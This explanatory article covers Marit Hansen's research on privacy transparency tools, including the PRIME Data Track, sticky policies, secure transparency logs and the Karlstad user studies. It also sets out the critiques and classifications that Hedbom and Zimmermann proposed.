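# Marit Hansen's research on transparency tools for people whose data are processed

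## What did Hansen mean by a transparency tool, and what problem was it for?

Marit Hansen is a German computer scientist and data protection official. In the 2000s she worked on software for people whose data organisations collect and process, particularly what she called transparency tools. These tools let people see who holds data about them, what the holders do with the data and how safe the data are. The main account of the idea is her 2008 chapter *Marrying Transparency Tools with User-Controlled Identity Management*. It began as a keynote lecture at a 2007 summer school of FIDIS (Future of Identity in the Information Society), a European research network. FIDIS's *Annex 2* lists the lecture under the same title.

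Hansen holds a diploma in computer science from the University of Kiel. By 2008 she was deputy privacy commissioner of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein and ran the department for privacy-enhancing technology at the state's data protection authority, the Unabhängiges Landeszentrum für Datenschutz (ULD). Much of her research was part of projects funded by the European Union. FIDIS and PRIME (Privacy and Identity Management for Europe), which developed prototypes, were publishing by 2005 under the Union's Sixth Framework Programme. PrimeLife came later, under the Seventh Framework Programme (2007–2013).

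She became state commissioner, and so head of the ULD, in September 2015. The state's premier, Torsten Albig, marked the change with a speech, *Rede von Ministerpräsident Torsten Albig zur Verabschiedung von Dr. Thilo Weichert* (2015). She still held the post in the ULD's staff plan of 12 March, *Geschäftsverteilungsplan* (2026). Ambrock is due to succeed her soon, according to ntv's report of 30 September, *Ambrock soll Landes-Datenschutzbeauftragter werden* (2026).

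The chapter draws on several of her other publications. It takes its vocabulary from the definitions of anonymity, pseudonymity and related terms that she and Andreas Pfitzmann of Dresden kept updating. Its description of how organisations manage identities comes from a FIDIS survey of identity management systems that she edited with Bauer and Meints in 2005. She also edited PRIME's 2007 white paper on user control with Leenes and Schallaböck. In the same year she and Sebastian Meissner edited *Verkettung digitaler Identitäten*, a report for the German research ministry on how separate data about a person get linked. Also that year, she worked with Fischer-Hübner, Pettersson and others on a study of interface design that includes a procedure for exercising privacy rights.

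Besides the chapter, two 2008 articles discuss transparency. *Privacy and identity management* (Hansen, Schwartz and Cooper, 2008) advises system designers and includes a short section on transparency tools. *User-controlled identity management* (Hansen, 2008) treats control over linkage as the concept underlying all privacy issues, and transparency as a way to warn people of possible links.

### Rights that depend on knowing whom to ask

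In European law, the data subject is the person a piece of data is about, and the controller is the organisation or person that decides why and how to process it. In Germany, data subjects also have a constitutional right to informational self-determination, which comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling on the 1983 census. Hansen takes this right to require that people can find out at any time who knows what about them.

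Directive 95/46/EC, the European data protection law of 1995, turned part of this demand into duties for controllers. Under Article 10, a controller that collected data from someone had to tell that person at least who the controller was, what the data were for and who might receive them. Article 12 let anyone ask a controller whether it was processing data about them, which data, for what purpose and for which recipients. It also required the controller to correct, erase or block data if the processing broke the Directive, for instance because the data were incomplete or wrong. Article 14 gave people a right to object, for example to direct marketing, and was meant to ensure that they knew of this right. Hedbom (2009), in *A Survey on Transparency Tools for Enhancing Privacy*, also notes the right to learn the logic behind automatic processing, a part of the right of access that Hansen's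 summary omits.

People can use Article 12 only against a controller they know about, and Hansen starts from the view that they have lost track of who holds their data. She writes that a few central databases used to hold personal data, and it was fairly clear who ran them. By 2007, organisations in every sector kept such data in many places, often across borders, and users were giving away much more online, some of it by accident. She expected keeping track to become even harder, with private individuals storing and linking data about one another and sensors potentially everywhere.

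Hansen sees this as a question of power. She wants a democratic information society to prevent steep imbalances of power and seek a fair balance, though not necessarily an equal one. She considers transparency necessary because it lets people openly discuss how power is distributed. She applies the same reasoning to a single transaction between a user and a service.

Hansen is also clear that transparency is not enough. Someone who has all the relevant facts may still have no fair choice, and processing that invades privacy still does so when everyone can see it. She thinks disclosing less personal data usually protects people better than "notice and choice", where a service announces its terms and the user either accepts them or doesn't use the service.

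Hansen compared personal data with food and medicine. Food producers and inspectors have checks during processing, such as dye in rotten meat and thaw indicators for frozen food, and buyers get a nutrition table with food and a leaflet with medicine. For personal data, organisations kept most checks to themselves and the individual got, in part, a privacy policy. The parallel is loose because every buyer of a yoghurt reads the same label, whereas an answer about personal data differs from person to person and must not reach anybody else. Hedbom saw the danger that an impostor who passes for the user would get the user's information and whatever control the tool offers over it.

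### Partial identities and linkability

Hansen combined transparency tools with user-controlled identity management, software that lets people choose what to reveal about themselves and to whom. She did so because people are better protected when they disclose less.

The underlying idea is the partial identity, the subset of a person's attributes that one situation calls for. Someone may have a nickname at the sports club that would be out of place in a business meeting, and people keep such things apart without much thought. In a computer, a partial identity is a set of attributes and identifiers, usually under a pseudonym. Hansen and colleagues define "pseudonym" broadly, counting every identifier except a real name from a technical point of view. An IP address, a cookie or a device's serial number is therefore a pseudonym too, whether or not its owner knows it exists.

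They distinguish observability, the possibility that others gain information at all, from linkability, the possibility of connecting data with a person or one set of data with another. In an online purchase, the vendor has to know the goods, the delivery firm the address and the payment service the financial details. If the customer uses a different pseudonym with each, none of the three has all the information, provided that they agree not to pool what they know. But the address and the bank account would normally carry the customer's real name, as the article concedes, so the separation works best at the vendor.

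How much an observer can link depends on how widely the customer uses a pseudonym. An observer can link all the transactions of a customer who uses the same pseudonym everywhere, but very few if the customer uses a new one each time. In an intermediate case, a customer uses a different pseudonym at each of two bookshops, so each shop can build up a history, but the pseudonyms don't link the two histories.

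According to Hansen, an identity manager should be user-controlled, making the flow of attributes explicit and leaving the user largely in charge of it. It should also be privacy-enhancing, keeping disclosure to a minimum and contexts unlinkable. Such a manager differs greatly from the account management and profiling systems that organisations run for their own purposes.

Transparency helps people decide whether to reuse a pseudonym, because they need some idea of what the other side has already gathered under it. PRIME's prototype therefore kept a log of past disclosures, called the Data Track.

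### The definition

In computing, a "transparent" system may be one that shows all of its details or one that shows none of them. Hansen relates the word to what a person understands, and notes that more information can reduce understanding or put people off if it is badly presented. She defines transparency tools as tools that can give the person concerned "clear visibility of aspects relevant to these data and the individual's privacy".

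Hansen uses "aspects" broadly. They include the flow of the data, the privacy policy, the actual methods of processing, the services offered and the software used. They also include the other party's reputation, guarantees that the processing is trustworthy and secure, and vulnerabilities and breaches that have happened or might happen.

Some of these things are easier to find out than others. A user's own computer can record what it sent to whom, and consumer organisations or other customers can report on a company's reputation. But often only the controller knows the actual methods of processing, and it may refuse to disclose them. This was one reason Hansen chose not to build on the definition of transparency-enhancing technologies (TETs) then current in FIDIS. That definition centred on counterprofiling, in which a person tries to infer from outside which profiles others may apply.

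Hansen also says that users should be able to act on what they learn from the tools, which requires both understanding and some possibility of action. A policy in impenetrable legal language, or a warning the reader can do nothing about, might meet the definition if read literally but would not achieve this aim.

A diagram from the 2007 report on linkage follows personal data as organisations observe, link and analyse them, then make decisions about, for example, a person's creditworthiness, suitability for a job or chance of developing a particular disease in the next ten years. The person affected is badly placed to notice a wrong inference or get it corrected. Hansen concludes that people would need transparency at every stage, about the processing, the organisations responsible and the algorithms they use. She presents this as the scope of the task, which no tool of the time came near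 to covering.

Whether anyone welcomes transparency depends on who is looking at whom. Hansen sets this out in a table of four cells, which she bases on *The Transparent Society* (1998) by the American writer David Brin:

| From one person's point of view | Tools that support seeing | Tools that prevent seeing |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | I can see what others are doing | Others cannot see what I am doing |
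| Unfavourable | Others can see what I am doing | I cannot see what others are doing |

Hansen's transparency tools belong in the upper left cell. Pseudonyms and other ways of keeping contexts separate belong in the upper right, so the "marriage" in the chapter's title combines the two upper cells. A person can consistently want both, because the openness applies to the controller's processing and the opacity applies to the person's own affairs.

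Hansen adds that the table reflects the perspective of an individual, not of society. Even for the individual, it holds only as a rule of thumb. Hansen and colleagues describe systems that detect stolen identities by comparing a card payment with the customer's past behaviour. Such a system needs a detailed profile, which puts it in the lower left cell, but it may protect the customer.

### Hedbom's objection

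Hans Hedbom, a computer scientist at Karlstad University in Sweden, whose department took part in FIDIS, PRIME and PrimeLife, quoted Hansen's definition in 2009 and found it too narrow. Hedbom objected that it considers only the end user. It leaves out those who act on users' behalf or in their interest, such as data protection officers. His replacement covers any technological tool that does at least one of the following, for the data subject or for a proxy, in order to enhance the data subject's privacy:

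- It informs them about intended collection, storage or processing.
- It gives them access to stored data or to the logic of the processing.
- It helps them with counterprofiling.

Hedbom counts an organisation as a proxy even if someone other than the user authorised it to protect users' privacy. That would include a supervisory authority like Hansen's own.

He then sorts the tools by several characteristics, and control is the most telling. A tool in the "promises" class shows what a controller promises to do but offers no automatic way to check it. A "read only" tool shows the stored data or what has happened to them so far. An "interactive" tool also lets the user or proxy change the data or influence the processing.

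The classification by audience separates tools for data subjects from tools for auditors and proxies. Hedbom expects tools for data subjects to present information plainly and to advise people on what to do about a violation. Auditors can cope with rawer output, but their tools should log their own use. A tool's scope may be a single service, a whole organisation or a conglomerate of organisations (Hedbom says there are four levels but lists three). Tools also differ in whether the user must trust the server, the user's own machine or an impartial third party, and some require trust in more than one of these. Hedbom's ideal tool requires no trust in the controller.

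Six years later Hansen's wording turned up as the definition of the wider field. Zimmermann (2015), in *A Categorization of Transparency-Enhancing Technologies*, quotes it as her definition of TETs, although she had used the term "transparency tools" and had kept her distance from the TET concept of the day. He also writes that Hedbom uses it, when Hedbom had quoted it in order to replace it. Zimmermann describes tools by twelve parameters, most of which he develops from Hedbom's scheme and from earlier work of his own with colleagues, and uses three of them to form six categories:

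| Category | Can anyone check the information? | When the tool applies | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion | No | Any time | Not a criterion |
| Awareness | Yes | Before collection | Read |
| Declaration | Yes | Before collection | Negotiate the policy |
| Audit | Yes | During or after | Read |
| Intervention | Yes | During or after | Control further collection or use |
| Remediation | Yes | During or after | Also correct or delete stored data |

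"Yes" here covers both technical guarantees and checks that a person or an auditor has to make by hand. Google's My Account page is in the assertion category because users can change and delete data there but can't tell whether Google shows them everything. Zimmermann observes that the page still meets Hansen's definition, which doesn't require the information to be true or complete. She does say elsewhere in the chapter that a tool's value depends on accuracy.

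Hedbom's objection is right about the wording of Hansen's definition. Hansen's chapter describes many helpers: authorities award privacy seals, supply settings and receive complaints, and trusted organisations help users decide what to do. But they all inform or assist users who do the looking themselves. Hedbom has in mind tools that may open data or processes which no data subject would be allowed to see. An officer could use one to stop an abuse without the people affected ever seeing anything. The definition therefore excludes such tools, even if the word "can" is read to include indirect visibility through an auditor's report. Zimmermann's scheme also supports the objection, since it starts from Hansen's sentence about the individual and then lists auditors as a possible audience.

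The omission matters little for the tool Hansen was designing, a program on the user's side for someone choosing pseudonyms and deciding what to disclose. It matters more for the long chain of linking and analysis in her diagram, much of which an ordinary person could not follow even with full access. Hedbom's replacement also has a gap, because reputation and security breaches, both on Hansen's list, fit his three features only on a generous reading. He does name both when he classifies the information that tools present. Combining Hansen's list of what should be visible with Hedbom's wider range of people who may look gives a better definition than either of theirs.

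## How would an identity manager show people what happens to their data?

Hansen's design starts from PRIME's prototype. The user would run the PRIME Console alongside the browser to handle web forms, pseudonyms and questions about privacy terms. The organisation at the other end would run matching software. The *PRIME white paper* (Leenes, Schallaböck and Hansen, 2008) explains the system through a fictional customer, Alice, who wants to buy wine online without telling the shop who she is.

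Hansen's 2008 chapter names three main components: pseudonyms with private credentials, privacy policies that the software enforces, and the Data Track. It adds four kinds of transparency tool to these.

### Proving one fact and attaching a policy

The wine shop has to know that Alice is over 18, but a passport would also give it her name and date of birth. With a private credential, she can prove only that she is over 18, without identifying herself. An issuer such as the state first certifies her attributes in a master certificate, and her software then derives the credential from it. The software can derive as many credentials as she needs, and nobody can link them to one another or to the issuing of the master certificate.

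Similarly, Alice's software encrypts her certified name and delivery address so that only the delivery company can read them, and proves to the shop that the encrypted text contains the certified details. If a customer fails to pay, a trusted third party can reveal the customer's identity under strict conditions. Alice's IP address could still identify her, so PRIME's software also connects to anonymising services such as Tor.

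In PRIME, the customer's and the shop's programs negotiate privacy terms, so the customer doesn't have to take or refuse the shop's terms as they stand. Alice can, for example, refuse newsletters in advance but have the Console prompt her if the shop offers an incentive. The agreed terms become a "sticky policy", which the software ties cryptographically to the encrypted data so that the shop's system can open the data only if it complies with the terms. If Alice lets the shop keep her home address for six months, the address carries an expiry date and the shop's system deletes it on that day.

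All this requires the shop to run PRIME's software and not work around it. Leenes and colleagues acknowledge that people can't take data back as they can goods, because copies may remain in several places. A sticky policy can control automated processing, but an employee who sees the address on a screen can still write it down.

### What the Data Track records

The Data Track was not Hansen's own invention. Pettersson, Fischer-Hübner and Bergmann (2007), in *Outlining "Data Track"*, set out the concept, and Hansen gave it a central place among the other tools. FIDIS's *'Data Track' for Increasing Transparency for End Users* describes what this log on the user's side records about each disclosure:

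| Field | Use to the person later |
|---|---|
| Personal data sent | Shows what the recipient learned directly |
| Date of transmission | Helps to find the transaction and check time limits |
| Recipient | Shows where to send a request |
| Purpose of collection | Gives a standard for judging later use |
| Agreed privacy policy, with any negotiated obligations | Serves as evidence of the terms |
| Pseudonym used | Lets the person prove that they made the earlier contact |
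| Credentials shown or received | Help the person to identify themselves again |
| The person's own labels and comments | Group related records, such as the bookings for one holiday |

The record has to include the policy because websites change their policies. A customer who returns to the page a year later can't be sure it still shows the version they accepted. Negotiated obligations, such as "notify me whenever my address is sold to another organisation", may not be on any public page. In a dispute, the stored copy may be the customer's only evidence of what the company promised.

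PRIME's software is also meant to withhold data unless the service at least identifies the controller and states the purpose. This turns the minimum notice that European law required into a technical condition for releasing data, and it guarantees that the record contains a stated purpose to which the recipient can be held.

At the time of Hansen's chapter, however, the log covered only structured information, such as completed forms and identifiers. It also can't show data a company has bought from others or inferred itself, so the user has to ask the company about those.

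### Tools for before, during and after a transaction

**Information on the other party.** Before any contact, a user needs some idea of whether the other party is trustworthy. Hansen doesn't think a company's own statements are usually enough, because they are neither impartial nor complete. She gives some weight to an established brand with no known scandals, and to servers whose security chips can prove that they meet certain requirements. Otherwise she looks to third parties. A data protection authority can award a seal, as her own ULD did, and a consumer body can publish a blacklist, as Sweden's Konsumentverket did. She has less confidence in customer ratings like those on eBay, because customers may exaggerate and the company may have bribed reviewers or invented them.

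Hansen brings together several existing proposals for making privacy policies easier to read. The Article 29 Working Party, a body of European data protection authorities, recommended layered notices, which begin with a short outline and offer the detail to anyone who wants it. P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences), a format from the World Wide Web Consortium, lets software read policies, so a user's program can display a foreign site's policy in the user's own language. Authorities could supply P3P settings that express national law, and users could complain if a site didn't work with these settings.

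Icons could help people grasp common terms more quickly. Hansen reproduced parts of two proposed sets, and the ULD later designed its own, with symbols for medical data, profiling and deletion, among others. Fischer-Hübner, Köffel and colleagues (2010) included the ULD's set in their *HCI Pattern Collection*. All such shorthand loses detail, and Hansen calls P3P's vocabulary a simplified compromise because countries understand privacy too differently to agree on a full one.

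**Online exercise of rights.** After a transaction, people may want to see, correct or delete the data an organisation holds about them. In 2007, most services offered no way to do this online. Customers could update their address, which helped the company, but usually couldn't see anything from profiling or scoring. Hansen cites Belgium and Norway, where citizens could view their own register data online, along with a log of who had looked at it that left out access by law enforcement and other security agencies. She wants organisations to offer similar access, or the user's own program to help write and send requests.

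Hansen and Schallaböck had already proposed adding information services to an identity manager in their position paper *Extending Policy Negotiation in User-Controlled Identity Management* (2006). The PRIME prototype had a news feed for security incidents, for which Hansen cites a diploma thesis by Antje Nageler at Kiel. Each item names a product and its version, describes the flaw, recommends a response and carries a digital signature. The user's program regularly checks the feed and groups related warnings. It also weighs each warning's priority against the user's trust in the provider, rated low, medium or high.

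In Hansen's design, a warning can lead to many suggestions. The user might install a patch, stop using a partial identity or break off contact with a company. They might also request access to their data, demand erasure, withdraw consent or alert others.

The fields Hansen lists are better suited to describing a software flaw than an event at a company. She also wanted warnings about privacy risks, for instance when one company takes over another and can combine the two customer databases. Nobody was publishing such information in a structured form.

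The Data Track would connect these tools to a particular person's situation. Thousands of people might receive the same breach notice, but only the log on each person's computer shows whether they ever dealt with the company and what they gave it. Before someone discloses data, the program could display the other party's seals and policy with any stored warnings. If a new warning arrived afterwards, the person could trace it to the transactions it affects and use the records of those transactions to make a request.

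### The access request, step by step

The workflow in Hansen's chapter comes from the 2007 study of interface design. According to FIDIS, the ULD was specifying the requirements for the function that would compile the request. It would work as follows:

1. The program finds the recipient's contact address. If the user gave the data directly, the address is in the Data Track.
2. The user narrows the request. The law lets them ask for everything that the organisation can link to them, but they may only care about one purchase. Stating the context also helps the organisation to find the data.
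3. If the user acted under a pseudonym, they prove that it is theirs.
4. The program chooses a channel that reveals nothing new. A user who never gave the shop an e-mail address can use a one-time address or an anonymising service.
5. If the answer is missing or incomplete, the program starts a reminder process. If that fails too, it compiles a complaint to the supervisory authority.

A slide on privacy rights in Hansen's April 2008 talk, *Concepts of Privacy-Enhancing Identity Management for Privacy-Enhancing Security Technologies*, lists exercising those rights under a pseudonym as a challenge. Before a shop hands over data, it has to make sure that they belong to the person asking. But if it asks for a copy of a passport, it learns the name that the pseudonym was meant to hide. In PRIME, the customer can instead authenticate with the old pseudonym, which shows that they are the same person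 without revealing who they are. This only works if the service can process such a proof. For services without PRIME's software, the Data Track would only give advice on how to pursue the request by legal means.

The last step depends on the authority. Access Now (2022), a digital rights organisation, found that complaint handling in the European Union was opaque and fragmented, and that complainants were told little about what would happen next. It also found cross-border complaints much harder to lodge than national ones. A program that writes the complaint spares the user some work but doesn't reduce the delays and obstacles that follow.

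### An illustration: a purchase, a breach and a request

The following case is an invented illustration, with Alice and her wine shop borrowed from the white paper.

On 1 March Alice orders a box of wine under a pseudonym that she uses only for this order. She proves that she is over 18 and sends a payment guarantee, along with an encrypted name and address that only the delivery company can read. The shop agrees to delete the encrypted address after six months. Alice's Data Track stores the details of the disclosure and the agreed terms.

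On 10 October a feed run by a consumer organisation reports that intruders copied the shop's order database in late September. Alice's program finds the March order, marks it and suggests an access request. The shop couldn't have warned her, because it has neither her name nor a lasting e-mail address for her. The consumer organisation doesn't find out where she shops, because her own computer compares the notice with the log.

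Alice asks for all data connected with the March order, proves that the pseudonym is hers and gives a one-time address for the reply. The shop answers only after her program sends a reminder. The shop's reply lists the order, the encrypted address and a marketing category, "likely business customer", which it inferred from the size of the order.

She compares this with her own record. A later Data Track mock-up from Fischer-Hübner and colleagues allows a similar comparison by showing the data sent next to the data the recipient stores. She finds that the shop should have deleted the address on 1 September, before the breach, and that she never supplied the marketing category. She demands that the shop erase both, citing the stored policy for the address, and the shop confirms that it has done so. If the shop had refused, she could have attached the policy to a complaint.

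Alice still can't tell whether the shop's list was complete or whether it erased anything. The intruders still have their copy of the address, but they can't read it without the delivery company's key. The request revealed a broken promise, but Alice was protected in the breach because the shop had never had her name.

### The limits Hansen states

The shop in this example was careless but eventually answered truthfully, and Hansen expects some parties to behave worse. An attacker won't announce an attack, and people can hardly notice when someone secretly reads or copies their data. As what she calls a partial remedy, Hansen proposes that users also draw on what others discover about surveillance, linkage or profiling, and that they be able to choose whom to believe. This can help only if someone other than the controller has noticed the abuse.

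Another difficulty is that without common standards, neither people nor programs can easily interpret what different organisations disclose. Hansen admits that international agreement on standards is hard to reach. Meanwhile, she relies on trusted people and organisations to help users decide what to do. Their help makes up for some of the confusion but doesn't allow much automation.

Warnings can also do damage. If many programs act automatically on a false report, they can set off a chain of reactions that is hard to undo, and someone may be liable for the harm. A digital signature shows who issued a warning but not whether it is true. Trust levels and a choice of providers reduce the danger, although a user who follows a single trusted provider remains exposed to its mistakes. A safer program would only suggest drastic steps, such as breaking off contact with a company, and let the user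 decide.

The Data Track creates a risk because it gathers in one place information that its owner has kept apart. Anyone who broke into it could see which pseudonyms belong to the same person. Hansen says such a store needs protection against unauthorised access, but her chapter doesn't explain how to provide it.

Some of the data also concern people other than the user. A reputation system, for example, holds ratings that people have given one another, so a full answer to one person can expose somebody else. The problem can also arise in the Data Track, where users can add comments. In one of FIDIS's examples, a user notes a phone call to make clear that "all our children are under 12". Hansen recognises this conflict but has no general solution.

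Companies may not want to take part, because they would have to reorganise internal processes and separate the user's data from trade secrets and other people's data. Hansen suggests that openness might attract customers who value it. But she also cites research by Awad and Krishnan, who found that consumers who want more transparency are less willing to let companies profile them. Such customers are less attractive to a company that depends on profiling. Leenes and colleagues give companies other reasons to take part, including easier compliance with the law and less liability if they store less data.

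When persuasion fails, people have to rely on the law, and even a legal right to access doesn't guarantee an answer. noyb (2025), a European privacy organisation, alleged in a complaint that TikTok had failed to fulfil a user's access request.

### Why disclosing less comes first

Hansen points to supervisory authorities, courts and political pressure when people have all the facts but no fair choice. Unlike a program on one person's computer, these can change the terms for everyone.

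Hansen ranks data minimisation above "notice and choice" largely because people often lack a fair choice. She still calls notice and choice the guiding principle of user-controlled identity management, but it protects people only if they understand the notice, have an acceptable alternative and deal with a company that keeps its word. A company can't misuse data it never receives, whatever its policy. Hansen therefore wants developers to build transparency tools "on top of data minimizing functions".

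The ranking also explains her remedies. Seals, independent reports and complaints come from outside the transaction, and they work best when the company has something to lose and somebody can detect the abuse. Minimisation also works against hostile and unwilling companies, and it reduces the harm from a breach that nobody reports.

An identity manager doesn't remove the need for trust, though. In the white paper, Alice browses the shop under one pseudonym, so that it can recommend wines to her, and pays under another. The two stay separate only if the shop chooses not to link them, which it could do because the same basket of wine passes from one to the other. In her 2008 talk, Hansen also lists video surveillance, biometric sensors and radio tags among the things that identity management can't prevent. FIDIS reaches a similar conclusion about places where organisations collect data without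 asking. An identity manager can withhold data only when someone requests them through it, which doesn't happen when a camera films people in the street.

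## Were the tools built, and could people use them?

Researchers built prototypes of many of the pieces Hansen had described. Much of this work took place in the PrimeLife project, which ran from March 2008 to June 2011. According to its *Project Final Report*, the project put private credentials on standard smart cards, where malware on the user's computer couldn't reach the secret key. *Final report on mechanisms* (Samarati, 2011) describes a matching wallet program that let people log in to websites anonymously. Somebody has to issue such credentials, however, which PrimeLife called a strong assumption.

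The Data Track runs on the user's side and can't record what a company does with the data afterwards, so PrimeLife also worked on a log kept by the company.

### A log on the company's side

A record of processing can itself endanger privacy. If a hospital logs every look at a patient's file, the log shows which departments treated the patient and when. In the 2010 talk *Transparency Enhancing Technologies*, Hedbom pointed out that transparency tools need strong authentication because they reveal so much, and that they require extensive logging on the server. In *Transparency Tools* (2011), Hedbom, Pulls and Hansen therefore required that the log not create new privacy problems.

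That chapter is Hansen's documented contribution to the log. The account below is based on an earlier version of the same system, which Hedbom, Pulls and two other Karlstad researchers presented without her in 2009 in *Adding Secure Transparency Logging to the Prime Core*.

*Cascading Privacy Preserving Secure Logs* (Hedbom and Pulls, 2010) explains that the data subject starts by sending the controller a public key and a couple of secrets. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the data subject's private key can decrypt. In the 2009 version, the secrets are two random numbers, and the user's program keeps a separate pair for each pseudonym. The server has its own pair for the whole log.

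The log relies on hash functions, which turn any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the input. It also uses a keyed hash (HMAC), a checksum that only someone with the right key can compute. Suppose the controller passes an address to a delivery firm. If K is the secret it currently shares with the data subject, the server adds entry number i as follows:

1. It computes an identifier for the entry, IDᵢ = hash(IDᵢ₋₁, Kᵢ), which looks random to anyone without the secret.
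2. It signs a description of the event, then encrypts the description, the signature and a random number with the data subject's public key. The result is Dᵢ.
3. It computes a checksum that also covers the previous one, Cᵢ = HMAC(Cᵢ₋₁, IDᵢ, Dᵢ), with Kᵢ as the key. A second checksum, made with the server's own secret, ties the entry to all the other entries in the log.
4. It replaces the secret with Kᵢ₊₁ = hash(Kᵢ), does the same with its own secret and overwrites the old values.

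The user's program still has the original numbers, so it can work out every identifier and fetch the entries one at a time. The server doesn't need to identify the user, because an entry is useless without the private key. The program can also request the latest identifier under a pseudonym, which the server returns encrypted. If the pseudonym is unknown, the server sends a dummy reply, so outsiders can't use the query to find out who its customers are. The program then recomputes the checksums and verifies the signatures.

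Suppose the wine shop has logged four events about Alice when an intruder takes over its server. The intruder obtains the encrypted log, the shop's signing key and the current secret, K₅, but can't read the four entries because Alice's private key is on her own computer. To alter the second entry unnoticed, the intruder would need K₂. The shop has overwritten K₂, and nobody can compute it from K₅. Removing the entry would also break the chain.

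The intruder does learn that Alice's pseudonym belongs to a customer, because the server stores it beside the current secret. The server also stores her latest identifier, which links one entry to her. Hedbom and colleagues' requirement allows this, since it forbids linking more than one entry to a person. After breaking in, the intruder can also write false entries or stop the logging.

Hedbom and colleagues were not sure that old entries would stay protected in practice. A computer may not actually erase a secret from its memory, and a database may reveal the order in which it received the entries. The pattern of a user's requests can also reveal information, so they list anonymous networks among the issues.

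None of this catches a controller that lies from the outset. The design assumes that the server follows the rules until somebody corrupts it, and PrimeLife assumes that controllers run the logging as specified. If a shop sells its customer list and logs nothing, the chain has no gap. If the shop logs a false purpose, the signature proves only that the shop's key signed the statement. The log helps against an intruder who wants to hide what they did, or a company that recorded an event honestly and later wants to change the record.

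Companies also pass personal data on to other companies. Hedbom and Pulls were looking for a way to start a log at a third party that has no direct contact with the data subject. By May 2011 the project had a design for this. Samarati says it would let people follow their data across several parties if those parties use the system and log their actions. The project had implemented the core of the log, but its final report listed support for arbitrarily complex chains of recipients as future work.

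The problem remained after the project ended. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, find existing legal and technical mechanisms inadequate for holding third parties accountable in fields such as open banking and healthcare. Pathak, of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argues that the European Union's digital laws can't work properly without a standard, privacy-preserving way to trace data.

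### Testing the Data Track

Karlstad University developed the Data Track through three European projects and ran the user tests. In the first project, PRIME, users could search the log by sorting records step by step into categories or by typing into a search box. Neither method worked well, because people didn't know what the system was doing. The team then piloted sentences with a gap to fill in, such as "Who has received my [address]?", and a timeline of small pages that users could browse with a slider. The team put off testing search on a large scale because it had no large collection of real records.

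The PRIME tests also showed that many people didn't know they had legal rights over data they had already sent. One participant thought a record of disclosures came "too late anyway because you cannot undo it". FIDIS reports that the designers therefore added a help window that explained the rights to correction and erasure and gave access to functions for exercising them.

PrimeLife's version showed the data sent beside the data stored. In tests, many users couldn't tell whether the records they saw were on their own computer or at the service.

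The third project, A4Cloud, dealt with cloud services, and its version had a timeline and a new display called the trace view. In the trace view, the user appears in the middle, with items of personal data above and internet services below. Clicking on a service draws arrows to the items it has received, and clicking on an item draws arrows to the services that have it. Clicking on the cloud symbol beside a service's logo opens a separate window that shows what the service actually stores, with buttons for requesting correction or deletion.

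Karlstad tested this version in three rounds, each with 13 to 16 participants, and revised the design between rounds. Participants worked through an online shopping scenario in the university's laboratory while thinking aloud, then filled in a questionnaire. They generally understood what the tool was for and could identify which data had gone to which company. Most said they would use it regularly, and in the last round most preferred the trace view to the timeline. But a sizeable share still confused the local records with those held by the service.

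The final version was a standalone, open-source program that displayed the location history Google already let its users download, so it didn't depend on companies running matching software. A map showed where a person had been, along with activities that Google had inferred from the phone's reports. When the user closed the program, it deleted its copy of the data and the temporary encryption key.

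In the first test of this program, several of the 16 participants thought the copy on their computer was synchronised with Google's, so they didn't see the point of deleting it when they closed the program. Karegar (2016), in *Data Track with Data Portability*, reports from three rounds of tests that people often didn't understand data portability, the right to take their data to another service. They couldn't think of when they might want to do this.

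Confusing local data with remote data can lead to serious mistakes. Someone who deletes a local record may believe that the company has deleted its copy, and so never ask it to. Someone else may refuse to use the Data Track because they think it gives another company a complete history of their disclosures. Some test users did doubt that their data were safe in it. At a workshop run by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute in the project, participants also worried that storing so much personal data in one place would create a single point of failure.

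Tests with samples of this size can reveal common problems but give only a rough estimate of how many people have them. A problem that affects one person in five has a 97% chance of affecting at least one of 16 participants. But if 8 of the 16 had a problem, the share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The confusion about what was local and what was remote is better established than it would be from a single test, because it recurred in three quite different versions. All three came from the same research group, however, so another team might have found a display that avoids it.

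The favourable answers deserve less weight because the participants who said they would use the Data Track regularly had tried it in a laboratory, with a researcher present and a task to complete. PrimeLife noted that what people say about privacy often differs from what they do. None of these tests measured whether anyone kept using the tool at home or disclosed less because of it.

### Warnings and icons

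Hansen's design also depended on people reacting sensibly to warnings. Early tests used a program that compared a site's policy with the user's preferences and showed a yellow triangle with an exclamation mark when they didn't match. Some participants panicked and loosened their privacy settings to get rid of the triangle. Fischer-Hübner and colleagues recommend a less alarming display of matching and mismatching puzzle pieces, with a short written explanation.

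The "trust meter", a mock-up from Karlstad, applied Hansen's idea of showing users independent information about the other party. It rates a service "poor" if the service is on a consumer blacklist or a privacy alert list, even if it has a privacy seal. A service on neither list is rated "good" if it has a seal or supports PrimeLife's functions, and "fair" otherwise. A missing seal doesn't count against a service, because most services lacked one, including those of privacy-friendly organisations. Users in the first tests liked the function.

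Users of private credentials often overestimated how much personal data a transaction needed, and therefore how much they were revealing. For example, someone who uses a credential from the road authority to prove only their age may think the shop has seen their whole driving licence. The proposed remedy was a summary page listing exactly what the program would send.

The ULD's main contribution to these interfaces was its set of privacy icons. One group, for social networks, showed whether a post would reach friends, friends of friends, selected people or everyone. The ULD wanted icons to accompany the written policy and hoped that programs would eventually read the icons automatically. Mary Rundle had presented a set of privacy icons in 2006 and Matthias Mehldau another in 2007, and Hansen had discussed both. *Incorporate Icons to Improve Privacy Policy Communication* therefore goes too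 far in crediting Holtz, Nocun and Hansen with introducing the concept.

The pattern collection of February 2010 rates each design by how much it had been tested. The Data Track has three stars out of five, meaning more than two preliminary evaluations, while the ULD's icons have none, meaning no tests with end users. Graf, Hochleitner and colleagues (2013) present the project's final results on icons in *Final HCI Research Report*. More than a decade after the ULD's set, Windl, Ortloff and colleagues (2022) still thought that using icons alongside privacy policies lacked a scientific foundation, and carried out two studies to help supply one.

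A related scheme, Privicons, came from researchers at Stanford University and PrimeLife. It consisted of six icons that the sender of an e-mail could attach to show how the recipient should treat the message. Each could also be typed in ordinary characters, so it could go in a subject line. The icons didn't enforce the sender's wishes.

### Access requests and data exports today

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 Directive in 2018, strengthened the rights that the Data Track was meant to support. People can get a copy of the data a company holds about them, including what it has inferred. They also have a right to portability, which lets them get data in a format that other software can read. This right covers only data they provided, knowingly or through their use of the service, so an export may leave out the profile they most want to see.

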